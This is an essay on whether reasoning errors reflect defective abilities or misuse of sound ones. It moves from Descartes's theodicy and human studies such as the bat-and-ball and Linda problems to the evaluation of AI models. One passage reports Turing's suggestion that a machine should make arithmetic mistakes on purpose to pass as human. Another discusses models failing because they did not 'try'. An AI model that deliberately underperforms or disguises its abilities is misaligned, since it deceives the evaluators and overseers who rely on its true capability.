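Frost and Fix hold that a sound capacity can be fallible. If they are right, a bad act need not come from an earlier defect, and the regress never starts. But this raises the question of whether the capacity's maker shares the fault, since a maker who could have made an infallible one chose not to.

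### Descartes's concession

In the fourth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy*, Descartes says he has no right to complain about how God made him. He argues that God owed him nothing, and that he can't ask for a smaller will to match his limited intellect, because the will is indivisible and nothing could be taken away from it.

Descartes then concedes that God could easily have made him so that he never erred, while leaving him free and limited in knowledge. God could have given him a clear and distinct understanding of everything he would ever have to consider, or made sure he never forgot the resolution to judge only what he clearly understood.

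The first method would give the clerk the correct total of every invoice, while the second would only ensure that he always remembered to check. With the second, he would still do his own arithmetic and judging, so it is hard to see what freedom he would lose. *Human Freedom* (Janowski, 2000) uses as an epigraph a passage in which William King allows that liberty may include a power of choosing either side, but asks why anyone needs a power that extends to choosing evil. Descartes had even less reason to think that freedom requires a risk of error, since he held that a person who always saw clearly what was true and good would be entirely free.

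Descartes admits that, taken alone, he would have been more perfect if he could not err. But he thinks the universe may be in some way more perfect with some parts liable to error and others not than if all were alike, so he has no right to complain that God did not give him the best part in it. God has also left him a weaker form of the second method, since by repeated meditation he can build the habit of withholding judgment when the truth isn't clear.

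### Two arguments from error

C. P. Ragland, in *Descartes's Theodicy* (2007), distinguishes two arguments that an atheist could base on human error. The causal argument is that a perfect God would not cause error, so if God made us and we err, our maker is not perfect. The general argument is that a good and all-powerful God would not even allow error, whoever causes it, yet error occurs. Descartes has to answer both, because if reason could disprove God's existence as well as prove it, he would lose his guarantee that clear and distinct perceptions are true.

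The theory of misuse answers the causal argument by attributing the fault in a false judgement to the person who judges. It doesn't answer the general argument, because the maker may still be at fault for not preventing the error, just as a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown isn't excused by the swimmer's choice to enter the water.

Ragland finds in Descartes a two-part reply to the general argument. The value of free will justifies God in allowing the errors people actually make, and the perfection of the universe may justify him in making people able to err. Descartes needs the appeal to perfection because, after his concession, he can't say that free creatures have to be fallible. He needs the appeal to free will because even if a varied universe requires some fallible creatures, they need not err every time they could, so its variety doesn't explain why God lets the clerk make this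 mistake on this invoice.

The appeal to variety is the weaker part. Creatures could differ in harmless ways, with some better at music and others at astronomy, and nobody has shown that the best variety includes mistakes. Descartes can reply that God's purposes are beyond him and that he only has to show there may be a good reason for allowing error. That is a reasonable defence for someone who believes he has already proved that God exists, but it gives anyone else little reason to think God was right to do so.

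Ragland considers the mixed reply coherent in itself but incompatible with Descartes's view of providence. Descartes believed that God has preordained everything, including people's free choices. In a letter of January 1646 to Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia, he imagines a king who has forbidden duels but orders two enemies to the same place, knowing for certain that they will fight. Descartes says that they still fight freely and that the king may justly punish them. God likewise knows what people will do, and he also gave them their inclinations. But if God can arrange which free choices people make, he could have arranged for them to make the right ones, so his respect for their freedom doesn't explain why he didn't.

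The twentieth-century philosopher J. L. Mackie used a similar thought to object to every attempt to excuse God by appealing to free will. He argued that if a person can freely choose well once, she can without contradiction freely choose well every time, so an all-powerful God could have made people who always do. Rodríguez (2024), in *Aquinas on Evil and the Will*, calls this probably the most serious challenge to the free will defence. Anselm could avoid it because he denied that God or anyone else can cause a free choice from outside. Descartes could not give the same answer without abandoning his belief that God has settled everything in advance.

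### Whether a maker answers for misuse

The same question arises for ordinary makers. Suppose the clerk's manager knows that one invoice in a hundred goes out wrong because a clerk has signed it unchecked. The office sends a hundred invoices a week and loses about ten pounds on each wrong one. For one pound a week, she could print forms with a second box where the clerk must re-enter the total before signing. If the box caught every mistake, it would save the office nine pounds a week after printing costs. She keeps the old forms, and another invoice goes out with the wrong total of 368.

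There is a good case that she shares the fault. She knew what would happen and could easily have prevented it without taking any decision away from the clerk. His carelessness doesn't excuse her, because the box was meant to deal with carelessness, and the law also has rules about misuse that a manufacturer could foresee. Nor does blaming him reduce her share, since blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them. She also has information he lacks, because he may remember one slip of his own, while she sees about fifty a year across the office.

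On the other side, foreseeing a wrong differs from committing it. Parents can predict that their children will sometimes lie, but we don't hold the parents responsible for every lie. It is also hard to say where the duty to prevent misuse would stop. The manager can foresee that some clerks will misuse the new forms too, by copying the first total into the second box. She might end up with a system that leaves the clerks nothing to judge, and they could then take no credit for a correct total. Finally, a person who gives more than she owes does no wrong by not giving even more, which is what Descartes says of God.

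The last of these arguments applies only between giver and receiver. A customer whom the clerk overcharges has received no gift from the manager, so he has every right to complain about her forms. The worry about credit is a good reason not to print the answer on the invoice, but a poor reason to leave out a reminder to check it. God could easily have given Descartes such a reminder by fixing a resolution in his memory. Descartes's remaining argument appeals to the perfection of the universe, but a manager can't plausibly claim that her office is better for having some careless clerks.

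Even if the manager should have changed the forms, a clerk who remembered the rule and ignored it has still misused his judgement. The manager's conduct reduces his fault only if it affects what he could reasonably have done. If she pays clerks per invoice and dismisses anyone who is slow, even a clerk with normal self-control might sign without checking. By Watson's standard, the first clerk's failure is then no longer clearly his own.

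## Are mistakes in reasoning slips or defects?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested people's reasoning much as a manager might try to find out whether her clerks get invoices wrong because they are careless or because they are bad at arithmetic. She could pay a bonus for correct totals, remind the clerks to check, or print clearer forms, and see whether the errors stop.

In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The most common answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x* cents, the bat costs 100 + *x*, so 100 + 2*x* = 110 and the ball costs 5 cents. According to *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, psychologists think that people who get this wrong have used 100 + *x* instead of 100 + 2*x*. People can make the same mistake when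 the problem doesn't involve prices. If a park contains 140 adults and children, with 100 more adults than children, the tempting answer is 40 children, but the right answer is 20.

### What each account predicts

If the people who answer 10 cents have a sound ability and misuse it, they should do better when they pay more attention, when money depends on the answer, when someone hints that 10 cents is wrong, or when the question is clearer. If the ability itself is defective, none of this should help much.

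These predictions need qualification. A person who never learned the relevant rule has a limitation, and effort will not help them either, although teaching will. A hint may tell people something they could not have worked out on their own. New wording may change the question, and someone who correctly answered the question they thought they heard did not reason badly. A bonus for accuracy helps only those who suspect they might be wrong.

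Wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem cluster at 10 cents, whereas random slips like the clerk's should produce many different figures. The error therefore has a common cause, but that cause could be a temptation that people are able to resist, so the clustering doesn't prove a defect. The problem is a good test of misuse because the answer is easy to check. Anyone who can add 10 and 110 can find out that 10 cents is wrong.

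### Linda the bank teller

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied an error that is harder to check. They told 142 Canadian undergraduates about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked the undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the undergraduates, 85% chose the second option.

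Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 10 out of 100 women like Linda work as bank tellers, at most 10 can be feminist bank tellers. By the conjunction rule, two things together can't be more probable than either of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge how well each description fits Linda, and "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller".

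They then tried what they called "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to follow the rule. In another problem, they asked students to estimate how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. Many students gave a higher figure for the second group, though it is part of the first.

| Question | Who answered | Broke the rule |
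|---|---|---|
| Linda: choose the more probable statement | 142 students | 85% |
| Linda: rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
| Linda: same ratings, but "bank teller whether or not" she is a feminist | 75 students | 57% |
| Linda: choose a statement to bet on | 60 students | 56% |
| Linda: rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with statistics courses | 36% |
| Heart attacks: estimate percentages | 147 students | 65% |
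| Heart attacks: percentages, after estimating how many are over 55 | 159 students | 31% |
| Heart attacks: estimate numbers out of 100 men | 117 students | 25% |
| Heart attacks: numbers, after estimating how many are over 55 | 360 students | 11% |

These results give some support to each account. The error rate in the heart-attack problem fell from 65% to 11% without any lesson in probability, so most of those students must have had the ability to get it right. But Linda's description still misled more than half the students who bet on it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 other students a correct argument for "bank teller" and an argument based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, 65% found the second more convincing.

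Training helped only in some conditions. When people had to rank eight statements, including the two about Linda, 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science broke the rule, about the same proportion as among students with no training in statistics. The graduate students in the table did better in a more transparent test, where they rated the statements. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that training doesn't change which description seems to fit Linda, but does help people see that the rule determines the answer. Similarly, the rising moon still looks larger to Kant's astronomer, though he isn't deceived by it.

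Expertise in the subject did not help either. Tversky and Kahneman gave doctors the case of a woman with a blood clot in her lung, a condition that typically causes breathlessness but very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of answers ranked the combination of an unlikely symptom and a likely one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone. Another group of doctors made the same errors, and most seemed surprised and dismayed when they discussed them.

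Tversky and Kahneman call an error a fallacy only if most people who make it would accept, after an explanation, that it was a conceptual error and that they should have known the right answer or how to find it. This is close to saying that people misused an ability they had. But Tversky and Kahneman reject what they call the "truth plus error" model, in which something distorts an underlying set of coherent beliefs. Kant's theory of error was such a model. They think the same mental processes produce both good and bad judgements. Judging by resemblance often works well, and the problems they set people are cases where it fails. If they are right, someone who misjudges Linda may have no sound underlying judgement that more concentration would have brought out.

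### Whether people misunderstood the question

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer explained the Linda results more charitably. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and people assume that a speaker gives them information because it matters. Linda's philosophy degree would not matter if the question were only about the conjunction rule, so a student could reasonably infer that the experimenter wanted to know which statement made more sense given her description. "Feminist bank teller" would then be a good answer, and the student would have made no error of reasoning. The ambiguity disappears when experimenters ask how many women out of a certain number fit each description.

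The heart-attack results fit this explanation only partly. "Percentage" is no more ambiguous than "how many out of 100", but replacing the first with the second cut the error rate from 65% to 25%. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that thinking of individual men makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other.

They had also checked for several misunderstandings. The doctors might have taken "partial paralysis" to mean partial paralysis alone, but 60 of the 62 who answered a question about this said they had not. They ran another experiment without using the word "probability". Students chose a sequence of colours to bet on, and won $25 if it came up during twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Whenever the longer sequence comes up, so does the shorter,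 so nobody should prefer the longer. But the longer one looks more like the result of rolling a mostly green die, and 65% of those who played for real money chose it.

A misreading of "probable" cannot explain these bets, though it may well explain some of the answers about Linda. In interviews, few of the students seemed to have noticed that one sequence contained the other. When Tversky and Kahneman gave a different group the argument for the shorter sequence, 76% accepted it. So most people could follow the rule once they saw that it applied, but the original question did not prompt them to check whether it did. To call their error misuse, we would have to explain why they should have checked without being prompted.

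### Cohen's argument that reason cannot be at fault

In 1981, two years before the Linda study appeared, the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* that no experiment could show that human reasoning ability is faulty. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with replies from many critics, including Kahneman, Tversky and the philosopher Stephen Stich.

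Cohen thought that the standard of good reasoning comes from our intuitions about particular inferences, because we can only test a proposed rule against those intuitions and adjust it until the two agree. Psychologists who want to describe people's underlying competence in reasoning have to start from the same intuitions, just as linguists work out the grammar of English from what its speakers find acceptable. Since the standard and the account of competence have the same basis, the competence cannot fall short of the standard. Cohen concluded that if people give wrong answers, then something has interfered with their performance, or they lack mathematics that has to be taught, or the experimenter has applied the wrong standard.

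This works well for the bat-and-ball problem. Someone who answers 10 cents accepts that 10 cents and 110 cents make 120 cents, and so already accepts the standard by which the answer is wrong.

Stich objected that people may still accept a bad rule after thinking about it. Some gamblers believe that black is more likely after a run of reds, no matter how long they reflect. If agreement with their intuitions were enough to justify a rule, these gamblers would be reasoning well. Cohen could avoid this result by relying on experts' considered judgements, but ordinary people's competence might then fall short of that standard. The students who preferred the resemblance argument about Linda may be an example, since they had the correct argument in front of them.

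The philosopher Edward Stein later attacked the comparison with language. English speakers can't all be wrong about their grammar, because their competence determines what counts as good English. Stein argued that the standards of reasoning don't depend on our competence in this way, because they also have to fit what we know from science, mathematics and philosophy. A town of gamblers who paid extra to bet on black after a run of reds would lose the extra money, even if they all found their reasoning compelling.

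Stich and Stein seem to be right that people's competence could fall short of the standard, so whether it does is an empirical question. Cohen's list still helps interpret the experiments, because an experimenter who claims to have found a defect must first rule out interference, missing education and a wrong standard.

### A month's income for the right answer

Economists have often suspected that people make these errors because they have little at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) for a right answer, while others could earn 13,000 shillings, more than the typical student's monthly income.

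The students who attempted the bat-and-ball problem also had a similar one about nurses. If 5 nurses take 5 minutes to measure the blood pressure of 5 patients, how long would 10 nurses take with 10 patients? The correct answer is still 5 minutes, although 10 is tempting.

Other students had to estimate how likely a person with a positive medical test is to have the disease. In one version, 1% of women screened at 40 have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Out of 1,000 women, we should expect 8 true positives and about 95 false ones, so a woman with a positive result has an 8 ÷ 103, or about 8%, chance of having cancer. People usually give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is.

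A third group used four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown to test a friend's claim that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. The test requires turning over the 8 and the brown card, but people often choose the green one, which can't disprove the claim. In an easier version, the student works in a bar and has to decide which drinkers to check for under-age drinking. The right choices are the person with a beer and the 16-year-old.

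| Problem | Right with small bonus | Right with large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and nurses | 38% | 48% |
| Medical test or similar, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Medical test or similar, in numbers of people | 25% | 33% |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 19% | 14% |
| Cards with drinks and ages | 59% | 62% |

The large bonus made the students spend about 40% longer on the problems, so they seem to have tried harder. But only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. In another task, an irrelevant number influenced the students' estimates just as much with the large bonus as without it.

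With the small bonus, 62% of answers to the bat-and-ball and nurses problems were wrong. The large bonus reduced this to about 52%, a drop of roughly one error in six. Enke and colleagues could rule out an improvement of more than 18 percentage points, which would still be fewer than one error in three. In a passage quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, Kahneman blamed the bat-and-ball error on many people being overconfident and avoiding mental effort where they can. The Nairobi results count against laziness as the main cause and fit overconfidence better. Students rated their confidence in their answers at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and people that sure of an answer have little reason to check it, whatever the bonus.

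Changing the content of a problem made much more difference than money did. Each student who saw the numbers and colours also saw the drinks and ages. Across all levels of pay, 14% solved the version with numbers and colours and 57% solved the one with drinks and ages, though both have the same logical form. This looks like good evidence that many of them had the necessary ability but did not use it on the numbers and colours. However, they may have solved the drinks version from their knowledge of bars, without a general grasp of how to test a rule. Smith's requirement that a capacity work across many variations would then count against their having the ability.

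### People who keep the wrong answer

Meyer and Frederick (2023) went further and told people that their answers were wrong. Their paper reports 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mainly on the bat-and-ball problem. They write in the abstract, quoted in *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023), that the wrong intuition often survives whatever reflection they can induce, and that many people keep it even when simple arithmetic contradicts it.

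The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that when Meyer and Frederick told online participants that 10 cents was not the answer, nearly half stuck to it. Another of their experiments suggested that most people get 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and people often know they did this. If so, the error is a correct subtraction that answers the wrong question. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, a 2025 article on variability in judgement, also calls it an oversimplification to treat the answer as an intuition that analysis failed to check. A vague feeling about the price should produce a spread of guesses, whereas people who subtract should all get exactly 10 cents.

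In one of the studies, which used higher prices, Meyer and Frederick told participants that the answer was $5 and asked them to write 5 in the blank. According to *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome*, 18% still answered $10. Some of them may not have read the instructions, since online participants can fill in a box without looking at them. Their answers would then reflect inattention to the survey and tell us little about their reasoning. Meyer told CUHK Business School, where he works, that "initial conclusions can be very sticky", even when people have put very little thought into them.

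*Intuition Can Lead Us Astray* also describes how Meyer and Frederick sorted people into four groups. The reflective get the problem right at once. The careless get it wrong but can solve it when they learn that $10 is not the answer. The hopeless cannot or will not solve it even then, and the stubborn insist on $10 after learning that it is wrong. The misuse theory predicts the errors of the careless, who already had the ability and needed only a reason to use it. It predicts the errors of the hopeless and the stubborn less easily.

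Repeated attempts did not help much either. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, followed 14,053 online workers who took a test containing the bat-and-ball problem up to 25 times. Scores rose by an average of 0.024 items with each exposure, or about one more right answer per 42 attempts. The whole improvement came from the minority who kept spending time thinking about the questions, so attention does help.

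### Ability and first answers

If errors were only random slips, people who missed one problem would be no more likely than others to miss another. For example, if one student in five slips on each of two problems by chance, those who missed the first should miss the second one time in five, the same as everyone else.

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported in 2000 that on many reasoning tasks, including the Linda problem, students who gave the standard answer tended to have higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Students who did well on one task also tended to do well on others. Stanovich and West concluded that random slips could not account for the errors and that limits on mental capacity explain some of them. They also took the results as some support for the standard answers, since it would be odd if the ablest students misunderstood the question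 most often.

Their evidence rules out random slips more clearly than it rules out misuse. A habitually careless person will also do badly on several tasks, and carelessness may lower her SAT score too. To tell low ability from carelessness, we need to know what able people do differently.

People who solve the bat-and-ball problem may first think of 10 cents, like everyone else, and then correct it. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this by asking people to answer the problem twice, first very quickly while remembering a pattern, so that they had little chance to think, and then with as much time as they liked. In seven studies, many of those whose final answer was right had already been right the first time. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) then reported in *The smart intuitor* that cognitive ability predicts correct first answers better than it predicts later corrections.

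Meyer and Frederick accept that some people get the problem right without reflecting, but Byrd reports that they are not persuaded that most correct answers come about this way. Byrd's own think-aloud studies found rates of correct but unreflective answers from around 20% to 80%, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem. Researchers also disagree about how far good intuitions extend. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, a 2025 study, describes earlier experiments in which people intuitively grasped extreme statistics but not moderate ones, and cites others that cast doubt on this limit.

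If able reasoners often start with the right answer, Descartes's picture of a person who holds back a tempting judgement fits only some good reasoning. Leibniz's advice to practise a method until the right thought comes unprompted fits the rest. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, gave people 100 versions of the problem. Those who learned to avoid the error were as likely to do so through immediate insight as through careful thought. After short training on conjunction problems and on problems like the medical test, most people gave the right answer at once, even under time pressure.

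### Failing to override and lacking the rule

Stanovich later distinguished two reasons why a person may give a tempting wrong answer. She may know a rule that would give the right answer but fail to override the wrong one, because she doesn't notice that they conflict or stops working before she has replaced it. Or she may lack the rule, because she never learned it or learned it too poorly for it to come to mind. Stanovich calls such learned rules and knowledge "mindware". Someone who lacks the mindware has nothing to replace her first answer with, so it would be misleading to say that she failed to override it.

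Many errors on the medical test are probably of the second kind. A student who has never learned to compare 8 true positives with 95 false ones will not discover the method just because someone offers him a month's income. Not knowing the method is a limitation, though it might count as a defect in a doctor who has to explain test results to patients.

The Linda problem falls between a slip and a defect. Tversky and Kahneman found that most people accept the conjunction rule when it is stated in general terms, and one student who had broken it said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." They compare such students to young children who know that pouring water into a taller glass does not usually change the amount, but still trust their eyes when the water looks higher. A person can know a rule without knowing that it outweighs an impression. On Fix's account, her capacity would not be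 fully developed. The graduate students who had learned statistics and still broke the rule in the transparent test have less excuse, if they read the question as Tversky and Kahneman meant it.

Nearly everyone who answers 10 cents knows how to add, so the bat-and-ball error is mostly a failure to override the intuitive answer. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* even suggests that such people probably have some access to the right answer. Still, not every case is a misuse. A person can make a habit of checking her answer by adding the two prices together. If she learned to do this at school, had time for it and skipped it, she misused a sound ability. If she never formed the habit, she is at fault at most for neglecting to form it.

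People in the hopeless group cannot find the correct answer, 5, but they can stop believing 10 once they have learned that it is wrong. Failing to find 5 is a limitation, while going back to 10 without a reason would be a misuse. Descartes's distinction between not knowing and judging falsely still applies.

The stubborn are the best candidates for a defect, since they keep an answer that the arithmetic in front of them contradicts. But one problem can't show whether they are unable to revise a belief or only refused to revise this one. To find out, we would have to ask the same people to reconsider other wrong answers, on different subjects and with different stakes. Someone who gives up most of them when the evidence is plain has a sound ability to revise and misused it on the bat-and-ball problem. If someone keeps nearly all of them, even when she has understood the objection and wants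 to be right, the fault is more likely to be in the ability itself. The large number of people who are stubborn about this problem wouldn't settle whether their stubbornness is a defect, for the same reason that Bacon's idols of the tribe were hard to classify.

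## Does an AI system that fails a test lack the ability or fail to use it?

Researchers can erase an AI system's memory of a problem and give it the problem again in better conditions as often as they like, which psychologists can't do with a person who has tried the bat-and-ball problem. They can sometimes examine the system's internal workings too. Researchers still disagree about whether a system that gave a wrong answer could have given the right one.

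In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing answered the claim that machines never make mistakes by distinguishing errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine prints a false statement, which can happen even when every part is working properly. For example, a machine that drew general conclusions from observations would sometimes draw false ones.

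Errors of functioning are malfunctions, while a machine may make an error of conclusion, such as printing a falsehood, either because it can do no better or because it did not use an ability it had. Turing's essay contains a possible case of unused ability. In his imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge could identify a machine that was too good at arithmetic, so Turing suggested that it should make mistakes on purpose. In his sample conversation, the judge asks for 34957 + 70764 and, after a pause of about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621. The correct total is 105721, and forgetting to carry a 1 into the hundreds column would produce Turing's figure. Turing doesn't explain the mistake. If a machine made it on purpose, the wrong answer would not show that the machine was unable to add the numbers correctly.

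### Questions and probabilities

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers who compare people with machines must control the test conditions for both. A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to calculate how probable each possible next word is. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Hu and Levy proposed a way to distinguish competence from performance in these models.

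Hu and Levy compared two ways of testing language models, using six models and four tasks. To find out whether a model follows the rule for plural verbs, for example, a tester can give it the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities it gives to "are" and "is" as the next word. Or she can ask it in words which is more likely to come next. The models nearly always did best when the tester read the probabilities directly, and the methods agreed less as the question moved further from simple word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to such a question does not prove that a model lacks the rule. They suggested treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers as its performance.

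The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Hu and Levy quote, rejected the distinction between lacking an ability and failing to use it in the case of language models. He wrote that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault." Hu and Levy take his reason to be that a model's probabilities follow from its structure, its training and the text it is given, so more time would not help it as it helps a person who has lost track of a long sentence. But a system can have an ability even if its failure to use it follows from its make-up and circumstances. If it couldn't, no human error could count as a slip, because human brains obey the laws of physics too. Hu and Levy also point out that more time can help a model if it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

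In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), He, Nie and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using only the internal states of small language models. The classifier scored 97% on syntax. When asked which of two sentences was better English, the same models scored 56.1%, and guessing would have got about 50%. Further training in following instructions improved the models' answers but hardly changed the classifier's results. This suggests that the models already had the information and got better at reporting it.

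However, a model doesn't necessarily use the information that a researcher can find in it. The right total in a drawer that a clerk never opens isn't proof that the clerk can multiply. The correction by He and colleagues, which lowered their scores to allow for whatever the classifier could achieve with random data, doesn't show that the model relies on what the classifier found. Hu and Levy's probabilities are better evidence in this respect, because a model produces its text from them.

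### Lucky successes and unlucky failures

A student can pass a test without knowing the subject, by cheating, or fail it despite knowing the subject, by panicking. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers allow for both possibilities when they test people, but almost always allow only for the first when they test language models. When a model succeeds, researchers suspect that it has memorised the answer or found a shortcut, but when it fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf think this double standard comes from a reasonable wish not to treat machines as human, but they see no justification for it.

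A model may fail a test of something it is able to do for several reasons. The test may demand an extra skill, as Hu and Levy's questions did. It may also compare models with people under unequal conditions. In one study of long nested sentences, people received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

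A model may also have too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that has to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars "because the ____ were too big." After a few rounds of internal processing it favours "jars", and after more rounds it favours the correct answer, "glow sticks". In other cases, one process interferes with another. Some networks have learned a general method for a kind of addition but still get new sums wrong because answers they memorised earlier get in the way. These networks fit Kant's theory of error well, since researchers have identified both the sound method and the interference.

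A failure can be excused only if its cause lies outside the parts of the system that produce success. This can be hard to judge. Language models can solve letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but they do worse when the tester shuffles the alphabet. One group of researchers took this to show that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run a computer program. Counting is an extra demand if the test is meant to measure whether a model can see that two changes are alike, but it is part of the ability to apply a pattern to any ordered set of letters, so in that case the excuse fails. Testers therefore have to decide which ability they mean before they look at the results.

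In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapt the traditional analysis of human ability to machine learning models. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes lucky guesses, and "tried" means that some failures don't show that the model lacks the capability. A machine that gives a wrong sum to pass for human isn't trying to add correctly, and neither is a language model continuing a story about a boy who can't add.

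Testing for a capability under this definition requires some sign of trying other than success. Otherwise a developer could explain any failure by saying that the model had not tried. A tester might check whether the output is an attempt at the task, with relevant steps and an answer of the right kind. If no available prompt or setting ever got a model to attempt a task, the model would resemble Lehrer's man with the horror of red sweets, and it would be of little use to know that it would succeed if it tried.

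### One model with two scores

On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. A harness, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*, is the code around a model that builds its prompts, processes its answers and keeps track of where it is in a task.

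ARC Prize, which runs the test, has a Standard harness that carries forward the notes a model selects. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
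| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the Standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in high scores and ran that comparison itself, so ARC Prize's own test of Astra, on games outside the public set, is better evidence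 that the settings matter.

By the counterfactual test, the model seems to have had the ability all along, because it succeeded when only the conditions changed. This reasoning assumes that the ability belongs to the model alone. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent of this kind as a language model plus its harness. If they are right, ARC Prize tested two different agents, and the success of one does not show that the other had an ability it failed to use. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder about a different test, asks why anyone should judge the model by itself when even ordinary chatbots come with tools such as internet access.

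ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it believes that a future AI with general human abilities should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and because a common set-up allows a fair comparison between companies. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the task. Suppose a manager takes away a clerk's working after every line of a long sum and leaves him only a slip of paper for notes. If the clerk gets the total wrong, he may be excellent at arithmetic but poor at choosing what to put on the slip. Similarly, Astra's 99.9% shows that it could work out the games, but its 62.7% still reflects a real shortfall in note-keeping.

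Evaluators can also give a model too much credit by ignoring the set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the reports should have used Sol's 62.7% instead. Astra still did much better, but the reports had credited the model with the effect of a better memory.

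### The Tower of Hanoi

A dispute that began in June 2025 is harder to resolve, because nobody has found a change of settings that makes the failures go away. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They used puzzles that could be made steadily larger, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

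The models solved small puzzles, got worse as the puzzles grew, and then failed completely. Near that point they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues then put a correct procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models had a basic limit in carrying out exact steps.

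Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. One objection was that the models ran out of room to print their answers, or stopped because they treated the list as too long. One model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." When Lawsen asked for a short computer program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always produced a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. According to The Decoder, he later called the reply a joke full of errors. Its objections still need an answer because they could be sound even if the reply was a joke.

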